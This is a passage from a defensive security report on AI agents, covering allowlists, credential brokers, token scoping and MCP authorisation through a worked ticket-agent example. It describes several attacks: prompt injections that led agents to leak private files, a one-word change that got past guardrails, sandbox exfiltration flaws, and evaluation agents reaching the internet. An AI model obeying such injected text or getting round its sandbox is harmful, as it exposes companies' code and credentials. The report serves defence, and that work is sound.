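The security of an allowlist also depends on what approved servers do with the data they receive. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that the security start-up AIR disclosed in October 2026. AIR's researchers showed that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate. The certificate caused that server to send a request containing information from the sandbox to a server controlled by the attacker.

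The sandbox connected only to approved servers, which was wrongly assumed to keep data from reaching any others. Because every connection was permitted, the sandbox's own records would have shown nothing wrong.

AIR's technology chief, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told his team that it did not yet know how to fix the flaw and needed time to work it out. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but could not rule it out. Hoffman thought the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably there during a challenge in which Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of its sandbox. The challenge was due to end on 1 September.

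In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the internet through an approved internal service, according to GitLab (2026). A company can restrict the outgoing traffic of services it runs, but not of servers that belong to someone else. For example, it can allow an approved package service to contact only the registries that the service copies from.

### The ticket agent's destinations

The ticket agent's harness and MCP servers run outside the sandbox and need their own rules, because a single list for the whole machine would let the test code contact everything the harness can.

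| Destination | Component that may contact it | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Internal copy of the package registry | Sandbox, during set-up only | Downloads of approved packages |
| Company's cloud storage | Harness, before the test | Reads of the test files, which it copies into the sandbox |
| Cloud metadata service | Harness | Requests for the temporary keys it needs to read those files |
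| Production database | Database MCP server | Queries |
| Code-hosting service | Repository MCP server | Reads from the company's repository and replies to the current report |
| AI gateway | Harness | Model requests |
| Anything else, including lookups of other names | None | None |

After set-up, the sandbox doesn't need a network connection, because the harness can collect the test result through a file or the program's output. Disconnecting the sandbox is much simpler than checking each request, and it removes the risk that the test code will find an unexpected function on an approved site.

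Requests to the code-hosting service should go through a proxy that checks the whole request. The service uses the same host name for the company's private repository, the public bug reports and any repository an attacker owns, so an allowlist of host names would let a hijacked agent copy private code into the attacker's repository. As in the fix for Cowork, the proxy should accept only the company's own token. That is not enough for this service, because the same token can read private files and post in public. The proxy also has to check the repository and function specified in each request.

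These rules do not cover tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search. The company would have to turn those tools off or rely on the provider's own restrictions.

Even with these rules, a hostile report can lead the agent to quote a private source file in its public reply. The rules allow the request because it goes to an approved service with the correct token and page, and the attacker can then read the reply there. A filter on replies could miss text that the model had reworded or encoded, as GitHub's scanner did with Copilot.

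The company could reduce this risk by letting the model choose only from a fixed set of replies. With eight to choose from, each reply carries at most three bits of information (2³ = 8), leaving aside anything the attacker learns from its timing. A token made of 40 random letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need at least 80 replies to get it, and about 27,000 for a source file of ten kilobytes. However, honest customers would also get less help. The agent could tell the customer with the wrong invoice total that the company had confirmed the fault, but could not explain what had caused it.

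## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Restricting the ticket agent's traffic and replies makes it harder for an outsider to extract the repository token. Keeping the token away from the agent altogether is a more direct protection. Anthropic argues that a credential that never enters a sandbox cannot leak from it.

Taken literally, this is true almost by definition. Companies usually want a stronger conclusion, that an outsider who controls everything in the sandbox still cannot obtain the credential. That conclusion needs three premises:

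1. The credential never enters the sandbox, whether in a file, an environment variable or a server's reply.
2. Code in the sandbox cannot read the place where the credential is stored.
3. The component that holds the credential sends it only to the service it is meant for.

Setting up an agent's environment can expose credentials before the sandbox's restrictions begin. GitLab lets a project run a set-up script before its agents start, for example to install packages. The script runs outside the sandbox and can read every variable in the job's environment, including the OAuth token of the user who started the agent, so a malicious package could steal the token during installation. GitLab recommends keeping the script short and requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to it. If a developer once saved a password in a repository file, that password also enters the sandbox, however carefully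 the company stores its other credentials.

The second premise depends on the sandbox. SharedRoot gave code in Claude Cowork's virtual machine access to cloud credentials on the Mac. The premise also fails if the sandbox cannot start, because GitLab's agents and Claude Code then run without it by default.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that adds the credential to a request, so that the agent never holds it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for sandboxes on a developer's computer, where a proxy on the host acts as the broker:

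1. The developer stores a key on the host.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the key, such as the text "proxy-managed".
3. The agent sends a request without the real key.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks whether its destination may receive this key.
5. If so, the proxy writes the real key into the request and forwards it over an encrypted connection.
6. For some credentials, the proxy searches the service's reply for the key and masks it before the reply enters the sandbox.

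If a hostile report makes the agent print the placeholder, the outsider learns nothing useful. An AI gateway's virtual key gives less protection, because anyone who obtains it and can reach the gateway can use it.

The broker's destination check needs its own list of allowed destinations for each credential, separate from the sandbox's allowlist. A sandbox may need to contact a public package registry, for example, but the registry does not need the repository token.

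Where the proxy inserts the credential in a request also matters. For what it calls custom secrets, Docker replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers (the lines at the start of a web request that carry details such as a login token), not in the body. If the proxy replaced the placeholder everywhere, an injected instruction could make the agent post a comment containing the placeholder, and the published comment would contain the real token.

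The proxy has to check replies for the secret because some services repeat the request's headers in their error messages. Docker's proxy recognises the secret in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that this filter can miss a secret split across several fields and does not inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous connections. The filter also covers only custom secrets, an experimental feature for services that the standard method does not suit. Developers have to rely on services not to repeat other stored keys.

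A broker can also block attacks that use the outsider's own credential, as the Cowork theft did. A proxy that overwrites the key in every request to Anthropic would have sent the files to the user's account, as long as it replaced the key in every header where Anthropic accepts one.

### Where the broker keeps its secrets

Docker stores keys in the host's keychain, which is the system Keychain on a Mac, Credential Manager on Windows, or a desktop keyring on Linux. Many Linux servers have no keyring, so Docker stores the keys there in a file that only file permissions protect. Any program that can read the file can take the keys, so on a server like the ticket agent's, the broker should run under a different user account from the agent's commands, or on another machine.

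The broker can also fetch a key from a password manager or a cloud secrets service when it needs one. Docker then stores only a reference to the key and keeps the fetched value for 55 minutes by default. This avoids a permanent copy on the host, but the tool that fetches the key has to be logged in, and that login needs protection too.

Docker's method works for credentials sent in web requests, but programs don't normally log in to a database that way. For the ticket agent's database, the MCP server can act as the broker by holding the password and accepting only queries. Both of the agent's MCP servers already add credentials that the model never needs to see. But the harness passes the database password to the commands it starts, and other programs can read the token's file. The company could fix this by moving each MCP server and its credential into a separate container.

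### Measures that are easy to confuse with a broker

| Measure | Where the credential is while the agent works | How an outsider might still get it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking secrets in logs and replies | Within the agent's reach | The agent encodes the credential or puts it in an output without a filter |
| Filtering the environment | In another process on the same machine | The agent's commands inspect that process |
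| A vault that the agent may open | In the vault until the agent requests it, then in the agent's context | The agent requests it |
| Credential broker | Outside the sandbox | The broker sends it to the wrong place, or code escapes the sandbox |

Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent defeated both masking and environment filtering.

A vault is an encrypted store that releases credentials to programs with permission to fetch them. It protects credentials from someone who steals the disk and makes them easier to replace. But if the ticket agent has permission to fetch the repository token, a hostile report can make the agent fetch it, and the model can then repeat the token in a reply. Some companies call a broker a "vault", so a product's name is not a reliable way to tell which it is.

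### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows (2026) is a system for running agents in GitHub Actions without the shared access to credentials that Comment and Control exploited. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the design assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. It divides the machine into containers with different privileges:

- **The agent's container** runs the agent and its commands. GitHub's aim is for it to have no secrets at all.
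- **The model proxy** holds the key for the model provider and forwards the agent's model requests.
- **The tool gateway** starts the MCP servers in containers of their own and has sole access to their credentials.
- **The firewall** routes the agent's web traffic through a proxy that enforces an allowlist.

A malicious package in the agent's container cannot read the model key, but it can probably still use the key to send its own requests to the model at the company's expense. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the model proxy to authenticate code already running in that container.

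Keeping all secrets out of the container is difficult because a coding agent needs the machine's compilers, scripts and settings. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. *Security Architecture* describes a mode in which the agent can also access the machine's home folder, where many tools save credentials. In that mode, secrets stay out of the agent's reach only if nobody has overlooked a place where an earlier workflow step left one.

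#### Reviewed writes

An agent without secrets could still flood a repository with pointless issues or post something harmful. GitHub therefore gives the agent only read access. When the agent calls a tool to post a comment or open a pull request, the tool saves the proposed action instead of carrying it out.

After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the saved proposals. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run. The rules can also remove web addresses and anything that looks like a secret. In a separate job, a second model then looks for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy breaches. That job cannot write to the repository and returns only a pass or a fail. If the proposals pass, further jobs apply them, each with a narrow permission. For instance, the job that adds comments can write on issues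 but cannot change code.

This would have blocked Comment and Control at two points, since the agent could not have read the tokens and its comments would have gone through review before appearing in public. The second model is a weaker safeguard than the fixed rules. It is usually the same model as the agent's, and it reads text that the attacker may have influenced, so an injected instruction could target it too. Suppose a hostile report leads the ticket agent to propose a reply that quotes a private source file. The file contains no token or web address, so the fixed rules would probably let the reply through, and only the second model could stop it.

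Delaying the writes also has a cost. An agent that has already finished cannot respond if its pull request fails a test.

GitHub excludes covert channels, which are hidden ways of sending information through something meant for another purpose. This is understandable because such channels are very hard to eliminate, but Meged's use of public download counts is close to one. GitHub describes the design in detail but gives no figures on how well it resists attacks. The system logs activity at the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway, so an investigator would not have to rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

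### A test of one broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker in use, Corvic Security Vault, which is made by their employer, Corvic AI. The agent cannot fetch a credential from the vault. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and a component outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests to that connector's host.

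Their threat model follows a credential through five stages:

1. **Introduction:** someone puts a secret into a prompt, a file or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation:** the conversation history, logs, memory and generated code acquire copies.
3. **Trigger:** an injected instruction or a mistake by the model leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution:** a token with broad permissions authorises the harmful action.
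5. **Persistence:** an outsider keeps using a long-lived token from somewhere else.

The researchers argue that a broker can eliminate introduction and propagation, because the agent's side has no secret to copy. They say a broker alone does not address execution or persistence, since an agent without the secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation. They are right about execution but seem too pessimistic about persistence. An outsider who never obtains a token cannot use it elsewhere, and their own risk score for that threat falls from 20 to 8 with the broker.

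#### What the researchers tested

Two experiments on 27 September 2026 each used a single connector, one for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other for GitHub. Code in the sandbox searched the environment variables and 12 places where credential files are usually stored, and tried to contact the metadata services of two cloud providers. It also sent requests to the connector's own service, to unrelated services, and to echo services, which return whatever request they receive.

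A sandbox passed the test only if the echo services received no credential and the connector's own service accepted the request. Without the second condition, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request as authenticated even though the code that sent it held no credential. The echo services' responses contained no credentials, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because the request had no credential. The requests to the metadata services timed out after six seconds.

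The FRED connector did not work because its settings put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the request's address, so the service rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues report this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. They scored it separately, so it is apparently not among the 16 checks, although the successful GitHub request is. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence. FRED's response did not show that it had received a key, so the key's absence from the echo services' responses could simply mean that the product had not attached it to any request. The case that the product sends a credential only to the right host therefore rests on the GitHub experiment.

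The researchers did not test redirects, in which a server tells a program to repeat its request at another address. A broker that followed a redirect with the credential still attached could send the credential to an attacker. They also did not test a connector whose own service an attacker controlled. They describe the study as small and say it is not a certification.

#### What custody does not solve

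Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales from 1 to 5. These are some of their scores:

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| A secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Injected instructions in text the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
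| A connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

People who work for the seller assigned the scores by judgement, so the order is more informative than the numbers. The low score for pasted secrets also assumes that employees stop pasting them, which a broker cannot ensure. The researchers themselves recommend detecting and blocking keys in chat input.

Excessive permissions remain the largest risk because a broker does not narrow what a token allows. Kenney and colleagues conclude that keeping credentials away from the agent is necessary but not sufficient. A company still needs narrow permissions, fixed rules about which actions may run, human approval for risky actions, clean logs and regular replacement of credentials.

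### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* claims that the company's sandboxes remove credentials "from the agent's reach entirely". On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker obtain the keys anyway. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, the attacker needed one genuine approval from the developer and could then change where the key was sent.

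The flaw was in how Docker Sandboxes handled kits, which are packaged configurations for agents. A third-party kit lists the credentials it needs and the sites that should receive them. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) explains that since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker had asked the developer to approve each request and recorded the approved sites. But the proxy never checked that record. It confirmed only that the developer had approved some use of the service's key, then sent the key to whichever sites the current version of the kit listed.

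Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a server on his own machine. He approved a kit that could send an Anthropic key only to Anthropic, then replaced it with a version that named his server. The next time he created a sandbox, Docker showed no prompt and the proxy delivered the key to his server. A new version of a kit could also add its server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt, so the network rules would not have stopped the theft.

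This protection depends on the broker sending a credential only where it should, which did not happen here, even though the real key never entered the virtual machine and no code escaped from it. The proxy was a confused deputy that used the developer's key on behalf of whoever controlled the kit. The attacker did not need an injected instruction, because the proxy followed the kit as part of its configuration.

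#### Severity and exploitation

In a description of the flaw reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker confirms that the product recorded approved destinations but did not enforce them. Docker adds that an attack works only if a developer who has approved the service later launches the modified kit. The attacker therefore has to publish a kit that people adopt, or take over an existing one.

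Docker gives the flaw a severity score of 5.6 out of 10, and Kennedy gives it 6.9 on the same scale. They differ on whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm would surely matter to a developer whose GitHub token was stolen. All of a developer's sandboxes also share keys unless the developer limits a key to one sandbox, so a single bad kit could expose a key that many projects use. PCQuest lists 13 affected integrations, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested only Anthropic's, but all 13 use the same code to insert keys.

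The Hacker News had found no reports of attacks as of 1 December, which is mildly reassuring, since the vulnerable versions had been available for only eleven weeks. But Docker's log recorded the connection to the attacker's server as permitted and did not show that the proxy had added a key, so a victim could easily have missed the theft. Anyone who updated a third-party kit during those weeks has reason to replace the keys it could use.

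Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations, and if a kit requests more, Docker now asks the developer again. In general, a broker should take its list of destinations from someone other than the party it is meant to restrict, and check every request against it. Developers could also have protected themselves by fixing each kit to a version identified by its exact contents, because Kennedy's altered kit kept the same name and location as the original.

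### Using a credential without seeing it

Even a broker that sends the GitHub token only to GitHub will send it with any request that meets its rules. Docker's handling of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and code repositories, has a similar limit. The private key stays on the host, and code in the sandbox cannot read or copy it. But by default that code can request signatures made with the key and use them to log in. While the sandbox is running, hostile code could log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow.

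The ticket agent would have the same problem even with a perfect broker. Suppose a customer's report leads the agent to request a private source file. The agent sends the request without the token, and the broker confirms that the request is going to the code-hosting service, adds the token and returns the file. The agent can then propose a public reply that quotes the file. The customer never obtains the token, so the company can end the misuse by switching off the agent's access to the broker, without searching for copies of the token. To prevent the misuse, the company has to limit what the token permits or check what each request would do.

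## Least privilege and the scope of a credential

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main aim was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the principle also limits what an outsider gains when an agent obeys a hostile report. If the ticket agent's repository token does not cover a file, the code-hosting service will not return it, even if the agent follows the report's instructions and requests it.

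### Work that nobody can plan

The access the ticket agent needs depends on what it finds, whereas a programmer can read an ordinary billing program and list the files and tables it uses. A wrong invoice total might come from the invoice code, a tax library in another repository or a damaged row in the database, and nobody knows which until the agent has looked. A single token for all reports therefore has to permit everything that any report might require, which is far more than most reports need.

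The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees the Model Context Protocol, says companies have often used OAuth on the assumption that a program and its user interact briefly. By contrast, it says, an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges as new information arrives.

Granting broad access at the start and leaving it in place can give an agent more access than it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the examples of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the company reviewed only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's excessive privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The six agencies warn that a system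 that checks permissions only at start-up can keep acting on an approval that is no longer justified.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises giving an agent the minimum access it needs for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Four limits

A credential's scope has four parts, and a company can set each of them broadly or narrowly.

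| Limit | Broad setting | Narrow setting for one bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read, write and administer | Read code |
| Resources | All 400 of the company's repositories | The repository with the invoice code |
| Audience (the service that will accept the credential) | Every service that trusts the issuer | The code-hosting service |
| Lifetime | 90 days | 15 minutes |

The agent would need a second token to post its reply, with permission to write on that one report and nothing else.

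A credential broker's list of destinations controls where the broker sends a credential, while an audience limit makes other services refuse the credential if it reaches them anyway.

OAuth uses "scope" more narrowly, to mean a named permission such as reading files. An OAuth scope can limit operations and sometimes resources, but it does not set the token's lifetime.

A loose limit on a credential can undo a strict one. For example, if a token lasts 15 minutes but lets its holder create permanent keys, an attacker who steals it needs only one request to gain lasting access.

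### Repository-hours

Suppose the ticket agent has a token for all 400 repositories that is valid for 90 days. The token gives 400 × 90 × 24 = 864,000 repository-hours of access. A token for one repository that is valid for 15 minutes gives 0.25 repository-hours, about 3.5 million times less.

This comparison overstates the narrow token's advantage, because the agent needs a new token for every report. At 100 reports a day, the company would issue 9,000 narrow tokens in 90 days, which together give 2,250 repository-hours of access. The broad token still gives 384 times as much access.

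Repository-hours measure exposure, meaning how many repositories a credential opens and for how long. Risk also depends on how likely somebody is to exploit the access and what they would gain. An attacker may be able to copy a repository in a few minutes, and a single repository may hold the company's most valuable code. The count is also the same whether the credential allows someone to read a repository or delete it.

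A short lifetime helps much more against disclosure than against misuse. An outsider who obtains the 15-minute token has to use it within minutes, but one who gets the agent to use it has no such deadline, because the agent will have a fresh token when it reads the next hostile report.

An agent that can read private data and post publicly can be tricked into leaking that data, as an attack called GitLost showed. According to GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, researchers at Noma Labs demonstrated the attack in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system GitHub designed to keep secrets away from agents. The agent read issues in a public repository and could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue containing instructions, and changing one word in it was enough to get past GitHub's guardrails. The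 agent then fetched a README file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment.

The researchers never obtained a credential, so hiding the credentials from the agent did not help. A token for only the public repository would have prevented access to the private file. That token would be too narrow for the ticket agent, which has to read private code to find the fault. The ticket agent can use a token for one private repository, but only if something other than the model chooses the repository. For example, the harness could look up the repository in a fixed list, based on the product the customer selects on the report form. A hostile customer could select any product on the form but could not reach a repository missing from the list.

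### How a company narrows a credential

With OAuth, a program asks an authorisation server for named scopes. Once a person or a company policy approves the request, the server issues a token with those scopes or fewer. The service that receives the token still has to check each request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. For instance, a scope for reading files does not establish that the user may read a particular file.

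The authorisation server can also write the token's audience, the service it is meant for, into the token. If an attacker breaks into that service and collects the tokens it receives, other services should refuse them.

A program can exchange its token for a narrower one through token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020. The program presents its token to the authorisation server and gets back another with a different audience or fewer permissions. The ticket agent's harness could exchange a broad token for one that gives access to the invoice repository and expires after 15 minutes, then give the repository's MCP server only the narrower token. The company would still have to protect the broad token, but only the harness would hold it.

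Workload identity removes the need for a stored key. The platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, and the program then receives a short-lived credential. The ticket agent's cloud role works this way. Cline's npm token was a stored key, and somebody used it eight days after Khan published the weakness. A credential valid for minutes would have expired by then. However, a platform usually confirms the identity of a whole machine or job, so malicious code running inside Cline's release job could have requested a fresh credential and published its own version immediately.

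Revoking a credential cancels it before it expires, but companies often fail to do so. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Revocation can also take effect late. Some services check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Narrow tokens are easier to revoke because, according to the Model Context Protocol, cancelling a very broad one disrupts every task that depends on it.

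### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current rules date from 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. The rules apply to servers that a client contacts over the web. A local server, which runs on the same machine as the client and exchanges text with it directly, should instead take its credentials from the environment. If the ticket agent's database server is local, the rules therefore do not cover the password in its environment variable.

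For a web server that supports authorisation, the normal sequence is as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, says where to find its authorisation server and, ideally, names the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client asks the authorisation server for a token. It must name the MCP server for which it wants the token.
3. The user approves, and the authorisation server issues the token.
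4. The client includes the token in every request. The MCP server must verify that the token names it as the audience and reject any other token.
5. If a later request needs more permission, the server refuses and names the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a new token, a process called step-up authorisation.

Step-up authorisation suits agents because an agent can start with little access and request more when a task needs it. However, each new request also includes all the scopes the client requested before. This spares the user repeated questions, but over a long task the token gains scopes and never loses any. The agent in the invoice case might need write access for one step and keep it for the rest of the session.

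The approval step also depends on somebody paying attention. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, though most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not measure carelessness. The ticket agent runs with no user present, so its owner would have to decide in advance which requests for more scope to grant. A hostile report can cause such a request as easily as an honest report can.

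The rules are also weak at the start. If the server does not name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, this list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but the protocol's own security advice names publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a server does this, a client that follows the rules requests them all. The advice justifies this fallback by saying that a general-purpose client lacks the knowledge to choose and that the user can decide on the consent screen. It also acknowledges that people turn down requests that list too many scopes. A server operator can avoid the problem by naming the scopes for each request.

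#### The ban on passing tokens on

An MCP server often has to contact another service to do its work. The simplest way is to forward the token the client sent, a practice developers call token passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this and requires the server to get a separate token from the other service's authorisation server.

The ban on token passthrough addresses a form of the confused deputy problem. If an MCP server forwards a token without checking it, the downstream service may treat the token as already checked, or may trust the request because it appears to come from that server. Someone with a stolen token could then use the MCP server to access data. Passthrough also makes the records less reliable, because the downstream service's log may attribute a request to the wrong party and the MCP server cannot distinguish between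 its clients.

A related flaw can let a hostile client benefit from approval that a user gave to a different client. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service but identify themselves to it with a single client ID. If the service has recorded the user's approval of that ID, it may not ask again when a hostile client connects through the same server. The MCP rules therefore require the server to ask the user to approve each client separately before contacting the outside service.

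Not all software complies with the MCP specification's ban on token passthrough. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an entry on the project page of the open-source MCP server rmcp-openapi-server, states that the program forwards clients' tokens to the services behind it and that compliance would raise problems of its own. One project does not show how common this is, but it does show that the ban depends on developers following it.

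Audience limits also require an authorisation server that supports them, and they do not prevent token theft. Amazon Web Services' *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) describes a flaw in one of its MCP servers, which connects agents to a messaging system. An injected instruction could make the server send its login details or an OAuth token to an attacker's address. With an audience limit, other services would reject the stolen token, but the messaging system would still accept it.

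### Whose permissions an agent should have

A company that narrows an agent's token must still decide whose permissions it is narrowing. The agent can inherit the permissions of the person it works for, or it can be a principal of its own, a party that systems identify separately and grant its own permissions.

Letting an agent inherit its user's rights is simple, and it stops people from using the agent to see what they may not see themselves. An employee who cannot open the personnel database cannot open it through the agent either. The drawback is that people have many rights that a given task does not need. If an engineer who can delete the production database asks an agent to fix a typo, the agent can delete the database too.

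An agent with its own account can have far fewer permissions than any employee, and it can work when nobody is logged in. But if many people share the agent, each of them can try to use it to reach data they could not open directly. The company also has more accounts to manage. The six agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that companies share among several agents or never change.

A system can combine the two by permitting only the actions in *U* ∩ *A*, where *U* is the set of actions that the user may take and *A* is the set that the agent may take. The engineer's agent could then not delete the database, because deletion is not in *A*, and the employee could not use an agent to read salaries, because reading them is not in *U*. An injected instruction can still cause any harm that lies within both sets, such as sending out a file that both the engineer and the agent may read.

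| Arrangement | Whose name the service records | Effect of cutting off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the user's credential | The user's | The user may lose access too |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's | The user can go on working |
| The token names both | Both | The user can go on working |

If an agent inherits an engineer's credentials, an investigator who finds a deleted table in the log cannot tell which of them deleted it. If the agent has its own account, the investigator can see that the agent deleted the table but not who asked it to. The IETF's token exchange standard solves this problem by allowing a token to name both the person and the program acting for them, provided that services record both names. Even then, the log does not show why the agent acted. In the agencies' example of the purchasing agent, the attacker's payments appear under a trusted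 agent's name and look legitimate, which delays detection.

Anthropic thinks the answer may be a blend of the two. Claude Cowork already combines them by giving each session a restricted token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own. The agencies lean towards separate identities. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, they advise companies to give each agent a distinct identity and authenticate its interactions continuously.

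The ticket agent cannot inherit the customer's permissions, because the customer has no right to read the private code and *U* ∩ *A* would contain almost nothing useful. It needs its own account, which should have as few permissions as the work allows because anyone who files a report can try to direct the agent.

### Standards work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity but has not produced a standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public how companies should identify and authorise agents, audit what they do, and establish responsibility for an action so that nobody can plausibly deny it. It also asked about controls against prompt injection. NIST received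 over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference session.

By mid-November 2026 NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI"), was still inviting feedback to help prepare a draft project description. A company connecting agents now therefore cannot wait for NIST's guidance.

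The Model Context Protocol has more immediate rules, but OAuth 2.1, on which they build, and their preferred method for identifying clients are both still IETF drafts. The protocol's July version also made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension, according to the identity company Descope. The extension gives a governing role to an organization's identity provider, the system that manages its employees' logins. This could take some decisions away from individual users, who are poorly placed to judge a list of scopes.

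### The Amazon Q flaw

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a flaw in the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. When a developer opened a project folder and activated the assistant, the extension read a configuration file in the folder and ran the commands listed there to start MCP servers. Each server process inherited the developer's whole environment, which for many developers includes cloud keys and active session tokens. Anyone who could put a file in the project could therefore act in the cloud as the developer.

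The extension wrongly treated a file in the project as the developer's own choice. In Wiz's demonstration, the command looked up the identity behind the developer's AWS session and sent it to an outside server. The cloud's permission checks worked as designed, because the credentials were genuine, and the attack didn't require a model to obey an injected instruction. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon deployed a fix on 12 May.

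Wiz and Amazon disagree about how much the developer had to do. Wiz says there was no prompt, no consent and no check of whether the developer trusted the folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the attack required the developer to trust the folder when prompted. Amazon may mean the editor's general prompt to trust a folder, which developers have good reason to accept if they want to work on the code. On either account, nobody asked the developer about the command itself. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)*, a copy of the public record, includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

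The case is a problem for both sides of the identity dispute. It is a strong example of the danger of inheritance, since a program meant to help with one project received all of the developer's access. But a separate account for the assistant would not have helped if its process had still inherited the developer's keys from the environment. The Model Context Protocol's rules would not have helped either, because under them local servers take their credentials from the environment.

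Short-lived credentials would have given only limited protection, because the malicious command ran at once, while the session was still valid. GitGuardian points out that an attacker with such a session might have been able to create new access keys and keep access after the session expired. This depends on what the developer's role permits. A developer who logs in to a test account for daily work, with no right to create keys, would have exposed much less.

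Since the fix, Amazon Q prompts the developer before it starts a server listed in a project. Wiz also recommends giving such processes only the environment variables they need, but doesn't describe this as part of Amazon's fix. If the process still inherits every variable, a developer who approves a malicious server by mistake gives it the same access as before. Passing on only the necessary variables would protect that developer too.

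Amazon's bulletin lists a second flaw, in which a link inside a project could point to files outside it. Wiz says users with version 1.65.0 or later of the affected component don't need to do anything, but Amazon fixed the second flaw only in version 1.69.0, so users should have at least that version.

Wiz lists similar findings in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, and one from 2020 in Visual Studio Code. The mistake is therefore older than coding agents, but the agents' cloud access makes it more damaging.

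### How many agents have too much access

GitLost and the Amazon Q flaw are good evidence that excessive access exists and makes attacks worse, but not of how common it is, because researchers look for products with weaknesses. The agencies' scenarios are hypothetical, and their joint warning is a considered expert judgement that includes no estimate of how common excessive access is.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages and verified 2,117 (8.8%) as valid. It also reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits, but cautions against blaming the tool because developers decide what to publish. These figures are fairly good evidence that people store agents' credentials carelessly. They are little evidence of excessive permissions, because how securely a credential is stored does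 not determine how much access it grants.

GitGuardian analyzed 6,943 machines infected in an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets on them, or nearly five per machine. Of the machines, 59% were used to run automated jobs, not as personal laptops. An agent with access to the files on such a machine could read credentials unrelated to its task. But the sample contains only infected machines, and the analysis does not show how many of them ran agents or what the secrets permitted. GitGuardian also sells products for this problem. The figures make it plausible that many agents can access more credentials than they need, but they are weak evidence of what share do.

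A company can estimate which permissions its agents need by comparing those it has granted with those the agents used over, say, three months. If a ticket agent's token covers 400 repositories and the log shows requests to 12, the company can remove the other 388 and see which reports the agent can no longer handle. The log must be free of successful attacks, or the company may keep a permission that only an attacker needed. Some permissions will look unnecessary because the work that needs them is rare, such as correcting invoices at the end of the tax year, and the company can grant those when the work comes up.

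## Deciding whether each action may run

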